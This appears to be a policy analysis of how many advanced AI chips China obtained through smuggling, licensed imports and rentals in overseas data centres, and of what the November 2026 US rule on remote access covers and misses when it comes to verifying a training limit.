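Epoch AI based much of its resale route on *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but said the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Their simulation covers shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and working cloud companies that serve as fronts, buying in bulk and sending part of the hardware on to China.

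In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist thought there was a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Press investigations then persuaded them that the trade was far bigger. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If every seller had that much, the listings would represent nearly 100,000 H100s. They call this data "patchy and likely unreliable", since some listings were probably fake and the largest deals would never appear on a public website.

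*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that 452,000 H100e were smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of roughly 194,000 to 1.3 million. The total combines Grunewald and Fist's figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 with 312,000 H100e for 2025 from ChinaTalk's own simulation. The simulation's result for 2025 was 240,000 before news of the Super Micro case broke, so that one case raised the year's estimate by 30%.

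The medians in the table come from Epoch AI's comparison, except for ChinaTalk's 2024 figure, which comes from ChinaTalk. Epoch AI's medians for the two years add up to slightly less than its median for the total, because medians of uncertain quantities rarely sum exactly.

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
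| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

ChinaTalk counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e. But Grunewald and Fist assumed that about a third of them were A100s, an older type with roughly a third of an H100's speed, so their figure is only 103,000 H100e. Based on its own inputs, ChinaTalk's total is therefore almost 40,000 H100e too high.

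The estimates for 2025 differ mainly over what share of the chips were Blackwells. Epoch AI assumes about half, more than ChinaTalk does. Over the two years, Epoch AI counts 23% more chips than the other two estimates combined, but its total in H100e is 47% above ChinaTalk's. A good part of the gap in computing power therefore comes from the assumed mix of chips rather than their number.

The three ranges overlap a great deal, but this is weak evidence that any of them is right, because the estimates share sources. Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of sellers and its usual range for sales per seller from Grunewald and Fist, and ChinaTalk used Grunewald and Fist's 2024 total unchanged. All three rely on many of the same newspaper investigations, and both estimates for 2025 draw on the Super Micro case. Any error in this material would carry over from one estimate to the next. For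 instance, Chinese sellers told reporters that they work with several distributors, so a chip that passed through two dealers could easily be counted twice.

A second article from ChinaTalk provides only a weak check on the smuggling estimate. It calculates that China's AI companies would need about 2.8 million H100e of computing power, almost exactly what the newsletter got by adding up supply. But that total includes chips made in China and chips rented abroad, and smuggled chips are only about a sixth of it. The true amount of smuggled computing power could be twice the estimate and the two totals would still roughly agree.

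### Legal supply and the licensed chips

According to Epoch AI, the alleged cases alone total nearly 300,000 H100e, about a quarter of the computing power China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk puts legal imports at about 460,000 H100e and domestic production at 904,000. On those figures, China smuggled in about as much computing power as it legally imported.

China bought about 1.5 million H20s legally, but each has only around 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so together they equal about 224,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). But the H20 has a lot of fast memory, and ChinaTalk describes it as arguably better than an H100 for inference. H100e are a reasonable measure of how much training China could do, but they understate how many users China could serve with models it already has.

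Since December 2025, Chinese companies have also had a legal way to get much stronger chips. President Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed in November 2026 that applicants had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The licences cover H200s and AMD's comparable MI325X, and run from December 2025 to May 2026.

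An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so these chips would have come to roughly 900,000 H100e. Six months of licences would have brought in more than Epoch AI's median for two years of smuggling. But very few of the chips seem to have arrived:

- In late February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).
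- By May about ten companies had clearance to buy H200s but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.
- In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, said there had been "minimal exports" so far, as The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reports.
- Nvidia said in November that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China.

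According to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, the disclosed records mark several of the largest orders, including those for Alibaba and Tencent, as "not shipped". It is unclear how many chips AMD delivered. Adding all 879,000 chips to China's stock would cause a larger error than leaving out smuggling altogether.

Licensed chips would be much easier to verify than smuggled ones, because a licence names the buyer and the quantity, but smuggling would still be a concern. The House Foreign Affairs Committee alleges that some of Nvidia's requests relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help make the sales, though no court has tested this allegation.

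### The opening declaration

A US–China agreement to limit AI training would probably begin with each side declaring its chips and their locations. China's declaration would have to include the smuggled chips.

If Beijing declared 300,000 H100e of smuggled chips, no public estimate could disprove it, because the figure is within Epoch AI's range. If the true number were 660,000, Epoch AI's median, China would have left more than half of its smuggled computing power undeclared. But if the declaration were honest, American officials who believed the median would suspect China of hiding 360,000 H100e that did not exist. Inspectors could count the declared chips, but this would not prove that there were no others.

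The Chinese government may not know the total either. Private companies bought most of these chips from private dealers, and nobody seems to have had a reason to add them up, though the government could order a search of company records. American investigators can find out much less because, according to Grunewald and Fist, Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments limit what BIS can investigate inside China. US intelligence agencies may have a better estimate than the public ones, but Washington might not want to show Beijing how they got it.

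Another way to find the missing chips would be to subtract those with a known owner from the number produced, but the public data is not nearly good enough for this. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April the institute corrected an error in its count of Oracle's Nvidia chips. The error had inflated its worldwide total by about 1 million H100e, which is more than the median estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China.

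So if China declared its stock of chips, either government's check of that figure could be off by hundreds of thousands. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 100,000 H100e could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, in about seven hours, and one of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Even if the limit were a hundred times higher, a hidden stock much smaller than the uncertainty in these estimates would be enough to break it.

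The owners would first have to bring the chips together, which would be difficult because many smuggled chips were sold in lots of a few dozen or a few hundred to unconnected buyers. ChinaTalk also points out that Nvidia would not repair a cluster of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could. A government that wanted to cheat could presumably buy out the small owners, but this would take time and somebody might notice.

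Grunewald and Fist's estimate covers only 2024, and the other two stop at the end of 2025, so a declaration made in 2027 would have to account for at least another year of smuggling that none of the three estimates covers. Smuggling would also be a problem for the American declaration, though a smaller one. If Washington drew up its list from sales records, it could declare chips that straw buyers, like those alleged in the Gatekeeper case, had sent to China.

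## How do Chinese companies use advanced chips outside China?

Chinese companies also rent many restricted chips that never enter China and are housed in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan. A verifier can find these chips more easily than smuggled ones but may not know who is using them.

Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a large data-centre complex in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. It estimates that the complex had 584,000 H100e by October 2026, based on satellite and drone images, the cooling equipment and company statements. That is almost as much as Epoch's median estimate for everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, the complex could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over an hour. Epoch lists the owner of the chips as unknown, and the customers could be Chinese, American or anyone else.

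### Why most of this was lawful

Before November 2026, US controls on AI chips dealt mainly with where a chip went and who bought it. Since 2023 they had also covered overseas companies headquartered in China, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. A Chinese group therefore could not freely buy H100s through a subsidiary in Singapore, but a Singaporean company could buy them without a licence and rent them to that group.

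Tan (2026) called such rentals "perfectly legal" as of May in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. However, Epoch AI notes that sanctions lists and restrictions on certain end uses still applied. In May 2025 the Commerce Department also warned US companies to take steps to stop customers from training Chinese AI models on American chips, according to *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Mint. With several companies between Nvidia and the final user, it was often unclear whether anyone had ignored the warning.

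Thea Kendler, who ran export controls under President Biden, told the Journal that his administration's last chip rule could have barred Chinese companies from using chips in countries such as Malaysia. The Trump administration scrapped that rule in May 2025 and did not replace it until November 2026.

Chinese companies have also rented chips inside the United States. The Information reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rented Nvidia's best chips there from the American cloud company Oracle. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer third countries because the American government can collect intelligence more easily on its own territory. Under a US–China agreement, it could at least send inspectors to a site there.

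### Renting from a local operator

In the simplest arrangement, a local company owns the chips and a Chinese company leases them. The Chinese company's engineers decide what to run, while the local company supplies the building, electricity and repairs. The host state can see the imports, the building and its electricity use, but it may not see the lease, which is a private contract.

By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia to use Nvidia chips, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a republished Financial Times report. Its two sources said that training abroad had grown steadily since April, when Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. The report doesn't give chip counts. Neither Alibaba nor ByteDance responded to requests for comment, and Nvidia declined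 to comment.

In one rental the Journal described, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which would have taken months to send over the internet. The engineers' employer, which the Journal did not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. At eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips.

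The company had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program in China, because large changes would be difficult once the engineers had left. The engineers divided the drives among four suitcases, instead of packing them all in one as they had the year before, so that Malaysian customs would be less likely to ask questions. They went home with a few hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

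The company that runs a data centre may not own the servers in it. In January 2025 Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers to lease. The fund's manager found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers and installed them in a Malaysian data centre. An inspector who asked the data centre who owned the servers would get the fund's name, and would still have to ask the fund who its customers were.

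Chips can also change users without being moved. Mint reports that a Beijing company took over a lease on 200 servers in Malaysia that the data centre had originally set aside for an American cloud company. A list of chips and their locations would not have changed.

### Chips bought for one customer

Sometimes a local operator buys chips at a Chinese customer's request. The operator owns the chips, but the customer has in effect decided on the purchase.

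INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, uses about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian server maker. Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist, owns one-third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer. Aivres sold 32 racks for about $100 million to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, which bought them only after Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer, Fudzilla reports. Lawyers consider the arrangement legal, according to Tom's Hardware.

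PC Gamer wrongly wrote that the chips "made their way to China", so anyone who adds up press reports could easily count them as smuggled. Indonesian officials would have seen an established national telecoms company importing computer equipment, which is normal.

ByteDance has a much larger project with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company. In March 2026, Tanna and Christy of Reuters, citing the Journal, reported plans for about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani had at the time. According to Tom's Hardware, Aolani was founded in late 2023, has a holding structure in the Cayman Islands and had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. It was not entirely clear who would pay for the new servers. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of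 over 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

Aolani said it follows all export rules and aims to serve several companies. Nvidia said the rules allow such clouds by design and that it reviews all cloud partners before supplying them. ByteDance did not immediately reply to Reuters. The 36,000 chips are planned, so they should not be counted as installed without further evidence.

Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new computing power for five to seven years. An agreement that took effect in 2028 might therefore apply to leases signed before anyone had considered including an inspection clause.

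### A subsidiary as the tenant

A Chinese company can also sign the lease through a subsidiary abroad. The operator still owns the chips and engineers in China control the work, but the customer on the contract is a local company.

At first, the company that sent the hard drives to Malaysia worked through a Singaporean subsidiary. In late 2024, as Nvidia and its sellers began checking end users more strictly, the data centre asked it to use a Malaysian subsidiary instead, which both companies thought might attract less scrutiny. It then registered a company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

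Malaysia's corporate register listed three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent company. This entry may have been accurate, but it didn't show the Chinese company behind them. The data centre's operator already knew which company that was, while an official would have had to trace the offshore parent's ownership to find out, probably with help from another government.

### An intermediary between operator and user

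The final customer is least visible when an independent company sits between it and the operator. The best-documented example is in Japan, where Datasection, a former marketing-services company, owns Nvidia chips and rents them out.

Datasection won more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer for much of its 15,000 Blackwell chips, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Wccftech. People familiar with the matter identified the customer as the Chinese technology company Tencent and said it dealt with Datasection through a third party. Benzinga (2025) places the chips near Osaka, while Asianet Newsable reports that Tencent is a client for sites in both Japan and Australia. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, neither confirmed nor denied this when asked.

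Datasection's accounts list a different customer, NauNau Japan, a business partner in Tokyo. It provided 30.5 billion yen in the year to March 2026, essentially all of Datasection's revenue from AI infrastructure, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. Datasection says the final customer is one of the world's largest cloud providers, which it has promised not to name.

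A Japanese official who read the accounts would find one Tokyo company selling to another. Lee and Chen's *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster* reported that Datasection ordered 10,000 B300 chips for a site in Sydney. An Australian official would know even less, because the owner, the intermediary and the end user might all be outside Australia.

Intermediaries also make it hard to limit the share of a cloud provider's chips that Chinese companies rent. Leon reports in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* that Nvidia used to refuse sales to cloud providers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. To apply such a rule, Nvidia would have to know whether a Tokyo company was leasing chips on behalf of a Chinese one.

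### What the rented chips could do

The table converts the documented rentals into H100e and shows how long each cluster would take to complete the 10^24 FLOP training run that Scher and colleagues would ban. The figures assume that utilisation is 40%, each Blackwell equals 2.5 H100e, and the unnamed company's chips were H100s.

| User | Place | Chips | H100e | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
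| Unnamed company | Malaysia, 2025 | about 2,400 | 2,400 | 12 days |
| INF Tech | Jakarta, 2025 | about 2,300 | 5,800 | 5 days |
| Tencent (reported) | Japan and perhaps Australia, 2025 | up to 15,000 | up to 37,500 | 19 hours |
| ByteDance (planned) | Malaysia, 2026 | 36,000 | 90,000 | 8 hours |

Tan downplays INF Tech's cluster, saying it is large enough to adjust a leading model but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. That is a fair point about commercial competition, but the cluster could still exceed a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP in a working week. Exceeding a limit of 10^26 FLOP would take INF Tech well over a year, while ByteDance's planned cluster would need about a month.

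Training suits distant data centres well. A training run works through a fixed set of data for days or weeks and no user is waiting for an answer, so the chips can be thousands of miles from the developer (Fortune, 2025). The Financial Times' sources say that Alibaba and ByteDance already train models abroad. ChinaTalk argues that network delays would probably prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large-scale training. Such delays would be a serious problem for a company that joined up chips at several sites, but much less of a problem within a single cluster, where the chips exchange data inside the building.

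Chinese data rules are a firmer constraint. They bar technology companies from moving private data out of the country, so if a Chinese client wants a model customised with its own records, that training has to happen in China.

Delays matter more when serving a finished model, because customers notice them. The Irish Times reports that Chinese companies use Southeast Asian data centres to serve customers overseas, while increasingly using Chinese chips for inference in China. ByteDance plans to use Aolani's chips both for research and to serve foreign customers, so an inspector who saw the cluster serving customers one month could not assume it would be doing so the next.

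A government could cut off access to leased chips to stop a customer from serving users from them, but this wouldn't stop the customer from using a model it had already trained. Once a training run is over, the customer can copy the weights to China and run the model there. The weights that the engineers in Malaysia took home would have fitted on one hard drive, though they needed 60 for the data they brought in.

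Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If he is right, the companies could have rented the chips abroad or bought smuggled ones. A year earlier, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek trained its models in China.

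### Chinese data centres and Chinese chips abroad

Chinese companies also run data centres abroad under their own names. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes them expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Jennings's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* says Malaysia attracts them with cheap energy and access to advanced chips. Grey's *Tencent Cloud launches Osaka Cloud Region and third data center in Japan* reports that Tencent's cloud business had two data centres in Tokyo when it announced one in Osaka.

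The host state can easily identify these operators, but an operator's nationality is weak evidence of which chips are in its data centres. A company headquartered in China could not freely buy restricted chips after 2023, so its servers may contain weaker or older ones. Many data centres also rent out only space, power and cooling, and their tenants bring the servers. A Chinese-run building could therefore contain an American company's chips, while an Indonesian company holds the chips that INF Tech uses. An inspector would need to know who runs the building, who owns the chips and who uses them.

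Chips made in China would pose a separate problem, because they would not appear in Nvidia's sales records or US licences. No export of Huawei's AI chips seems to have been publicly verified, and Huawei has few to spare. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory.

Even a small shipment of Huawei chips could be enough for a 10^24 FLOP run. Based on ChinaTalk's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three quarters of the computing power of an H100, so about 1,300 of them would equal 1,000 H100s and could complete the run in 29 days. That is 0.2% of the 650,000 that ChinaTalk estimates China has acquired. The run could take longer if the chips perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. Huawei, Chinese customs and the importing country would hold the evidence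 of such a shipment, so the United States would depend on one of them to disclose it.

### How much do Chinese companies rent?

There is no sound estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent outside China. ChinaTalk's median estimate is the equivalent of 1,026,000 H100 chips, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, but its author calls this figure "the mother of all uncertainties". If the median is right, China gets more computing power from rental than from either smuggling or its own factories.

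ChinaTalk's calculation assigns a range to each known Chinese project abroad and to data centres in other regions, then allows for undiscovered rentals. A cluster in Johor linked to ByteDance and Oracle affects the result most. The four rentals in the table above total about 136,000 H100e, even if Aolani finishes its cluster and Tencent uses every Datasection chip. That is only 13% of ChinaTalk's median, so most of the total depends on much less certain information about who is using which chips.

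King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. King reached the upper figure by taking the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracting chips that cloud companies do not own, chips sold to China, and chips reserved for leading American developers. The true figure could be that high only if Chinese companies rented all the remaining chips. The lower figure comes from press reports of Chinese rentals, and King thinks it is closer to the truth if those reports are accurate.

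The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, says remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard. By ChinaTalk's figures, the share was already 37% in April 2026. The institute may have expected China's domestic stock to grow faster, but there is also little agreement on the starting point.

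Cloud companies know more about their own customers than any of these researchers do. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their computing power served companies based in China, and none would say.

After the November rule, Asian operators that had rented chips to Tencent and other Chinese companies tried to find American customers instead, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The rental price of a B300 fell by 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The fall is consistent with a large loss of Chinese demand, but the price had already been falling in October, before the rule. Both the prices and the account of the operators also come from a start-up that is building an exchange for computing power. The fall can't be used to estimate how many chips Chinese companies had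 been renting.

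## What do US rules on foreign data centres cover?

On 19 November 2026, the United States began to restrict how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows the centre will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to five countries where BIS thinks diversion is especially likely.

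Earlier controls mostly did not cover rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Megaspeed's rush of purchases came just before this rule. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The November 2026 rule formally repealed it. For most of 2026, a seller needed a licence to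 ship an H200 to China, but a Chinese company could generally rent a faster Blackwell chip in Malaysia without one.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes the licence depend on the customer's nationality rather than the data centre's location. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as Chinese even if it rents chips in Japan. Companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, face the same limit.

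A supplier needs a licence if a data centre gives such companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the combined TPP of all the relevant chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so about 750 of them reach the threshold, as do roughly 300 B200s. The smallest documented rental described earlier, 2,400 chips in Malaysia, would total about 38 million if the chips were H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice the new threshold without a licence as a low-volume order, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a note by the law firm WilmerHale.

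Data centres count together towards the threshold if they are "linked", meaning a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several linked buildings. The table applies the threshold to a Chinese company that rents H100s, and shows how long the chips would need for the 10^24 FLOP run that Scher and colleagues would ban, again at 40% utilisation.

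| Chips rented | Aggregate TPP | Licence needed? | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 at one site | 11.2 million | No | 41 days |
| 300 at each of three linked sites | 14.4 million | Yes | 32 days |
| 700 from each of three separate providers | 11.2 million each | Probably not | 14 days, if training works across the sites |

In the last row, the customer might connect the three sites itself and run one training job across them. The sites would then arguably be linked. But a supplier or operator needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in US export law includes having good reason to know. Each of the three providers might not know about the other two.

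The rule is also unclear about whether an operator must add up the computing power that unrelated companies rent in the same building, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). For example, two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 400 H100s there would have 6.4 million TPP each and 12.8 million together.

A more basic problem for verification is that the threshold depends on how many chips a customer has, regardless of how long it keeps them. A company that rented 700 H100s for a year could perform almost 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly nine times the limit that Scher and colleagues proposed, without its supplier needing a licence. The threshold would work much better with a limit of 10^26 FLOP, which 700 H100s would take about 11 years to reach.

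### Finding out who the customer is

Suppliers must obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers and whether Chinese companies or individuals directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows about a restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The supplier must resolve the doubt before making the sale.

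The rule also covers customers who use the chips on someone else's behalf. A data centre may need a licence if its customer is a Japanese company that trains, helps to train or supplies models for a Chinese one. Datasection's listed customer, for example, is a Tokyo intermediary. Before Datasection bought more chips, it would have to satisfy its supplier that the final user was not Chinese, or the supplier would need a licence. Datasection might be able to do this without naming the final user, but naming only the Tokyo company would no longer be enough.

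Such questions work only if the answers are honest, and an offshore holding company can still hide the real owner. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that operators may also have to rewrite their contracts to get the right to ask about their customers' customers.

### Chips already installed

Many Chinese companies rent chips that arrived before November 2026, so a rule covering only new shipments would have had little effect on those rentals for years. BIS deals with this by treating a change of use as a transfer. If an operator in Indonesia lawfully imports 1,000 H100s for an American customer and later leases them to a Chinese one, it needs a licence at that point, even though the chips never move.

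Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. They must hold the licence by then, so an operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline because BIS is slow. It is also not quite clear who must apply, because the 90-day clause covers data centres that provide a "significant volume" of computing power and BIS does not define that term. The 12 million figure is a reasonable guess, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

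An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a cloud company that plans to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips. It is less serious for one with a five-year lease, a single Chinese tenant and no plans to expand, although BIS could still try to penalise it.

BIS also claims that some past rentals were illegal. An older rule required a licence to supply advanced chips "for" a Chinese company. According to the November text, that rule had always covered data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. If BIS is right, arrangements that lawyers had considered lawful, such as INF Tech's in Jakarta, may have needed a licence. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

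Operators have some reason to be confused, because as recently as June BIS had told genuine data-centre operators that its guidance on the older rule did not require them to stop using their chips "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). If many companies now report themselves, BIS would get a much better record of who rented what, but a company that thinks it did nothing wrong has little incentive to report itself.

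### Exemptions and country rules

Chinese companies can still rent as much computing power as they like for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that a website shows its users. The system must do nothing else, and it does not qualify if it generates text, images, audio, video or software. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS.

ByteDance might be able to use this exemption for some of its rented chips, because its app TikTok depends on recommendations. But chips that rank videos can also train a language model. The supplier would report the customer's stated use, so BIS would need another way to find out if the customer had switched.

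The country rules apply to shipments regardless of how the customer uses the chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. A shipment of 700 H100s to a Malaysian company would need a licence even though it is below the data-centre threshold. BIS decides applications case by case and considers how well the country's own export controls work and how closely it coordinates with BIS, according to National Law Review (2026).

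Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from these country licences if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report, but they are not exempt from the data-centre licence. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a country licence, but it or its supplier needs a data-centre licence if Chinese customers get more than 12 million TPP of them.

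Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also require a licence, unless every party is on a list of preapproved entities. BIS presumes that it will approve these applications.

The rule applies to exports and to transfers abroad, so it does not seem to cover chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States.

### What the rule would tell a verifier

If companies comply, BIS will know far more about rented chips than before. Licence applications should identify large Chinese tenants, and the monthly reports will show where American companies are installing chips in the five countries. These reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. They are not required to include serial numbers, so an inspector who later visited a site could use them to check the number of chips but not whether they were the same ones.

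All of this information goes to the US government. China would learn about it only if the US chose to share it, and could not check what it was told. The rule also limits access to chips but does not check what they are used for. A Chinese company licensed to use 5,000 chips in Johor could use them to serve customers or to train a model that an agreement prohibited. Refusing a licence would also stop some uses that no training limit would forbid.

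The rule also depends on American technology. BIS kept the older provision that covers advanced chips made abroad with US technology. But the US government can threaten to withhold chips only from operators that want to buy them, so it would have much less influence over a data centre that used Huawei chips.

BIS may also be too small to do the work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), written before the new rule, found that the agency already struggled to enforce existing controls because of its small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap. The agency must now review licences for five more countries and for large Chinese tenants at data centres worldwide, with the first big deadline in February.

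Avellar and Grunewald recommend that private auditors accredited by BIS do much of the checking, but no accreditation system exists yet. The new rule leaves most of the initial work to suppliers and operators. This reduces the burden on BIS, but these companies earn money from the customers they are supposed to investigate.

Avellar and Grunewald describe a programme for approved foreign data centres, which had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. They suggest that BIS could require inventories more widely. BIS instead abolished the programme along with the AI Diffusion Rule, removing a source of records that a verifier could have used.

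The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the new rule, but says in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen this happen before. WilmerHale take this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Any such disagreement may matter if officials who doubted the rule now have to decide the applications.

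### The arguments over the rule

The US government calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese company that can't buy 10,000 Blackwell chips gets most of the benefit by renting them, so a ban on buying has little effect if rental is unlimited. According to the official text, this computing power could help China's military and intelligence services develop weapons or conduct cyber-espionage. The rule still allows ordinary business, because BIS can grant licences and small rentals don't need one.

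This is a fairly strong case if one accepts the aim of keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies. Rental should also be easier to police than smuggling, because most data-centre operators are known businesses. Some operators with Chinese customers began looking for American customers within weeks, which suggests that they take the rule seriously. Chinese AI companies had tried to secure capacity abroad before the rule came out, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Signing early gave them little protection, because the rule doesn't exempt existing leases.

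China rejects the rule's aim. The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions* reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and misusing export controls. The commerce ministry said the measures could undermine trade rules and disrupt the supply of chips, and it called for consultation while hinting at retaliation. Neither objection is about monitoring as such, so China's response gives little evidence of whether it would accept checks on rented chips in an agreement that also restricted American companies.

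Nvidia lobbied against limits on remote access and argued that they would backfire. It has an interest in selling to data centres with Chinese tenants, but its concern has some basis. If the US government refuses most licences, foreign operators with Chinese customers will have more reason to buy Chinese chips once enough are available, and American officials will know less about those chips than about Nvidia's.

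Industry lawyers object mainly to the rule's cost and vagueness. Operators must work out how much computing power each customer can use across connected sites and trace ownership through layers of companies. The rule also tightens checks on who designs the chips factories make, to stop companies from using foreign designers to get around the controls. As a side effect, Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized". Holland & Knight expects this to immediately disrupt the business of any that don't already have approval.

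BIS also may not have the power to do all this. It earlier advised that providing computing power is a service, not an export, because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over such services, but Congress did not pass the bill. In the November rule, BIS tries to avoid the problem by regulating the chips and what their holders use them for. WilmerHale think it is unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule, so a company that loses a large Chinese customer might well challenge it in court.

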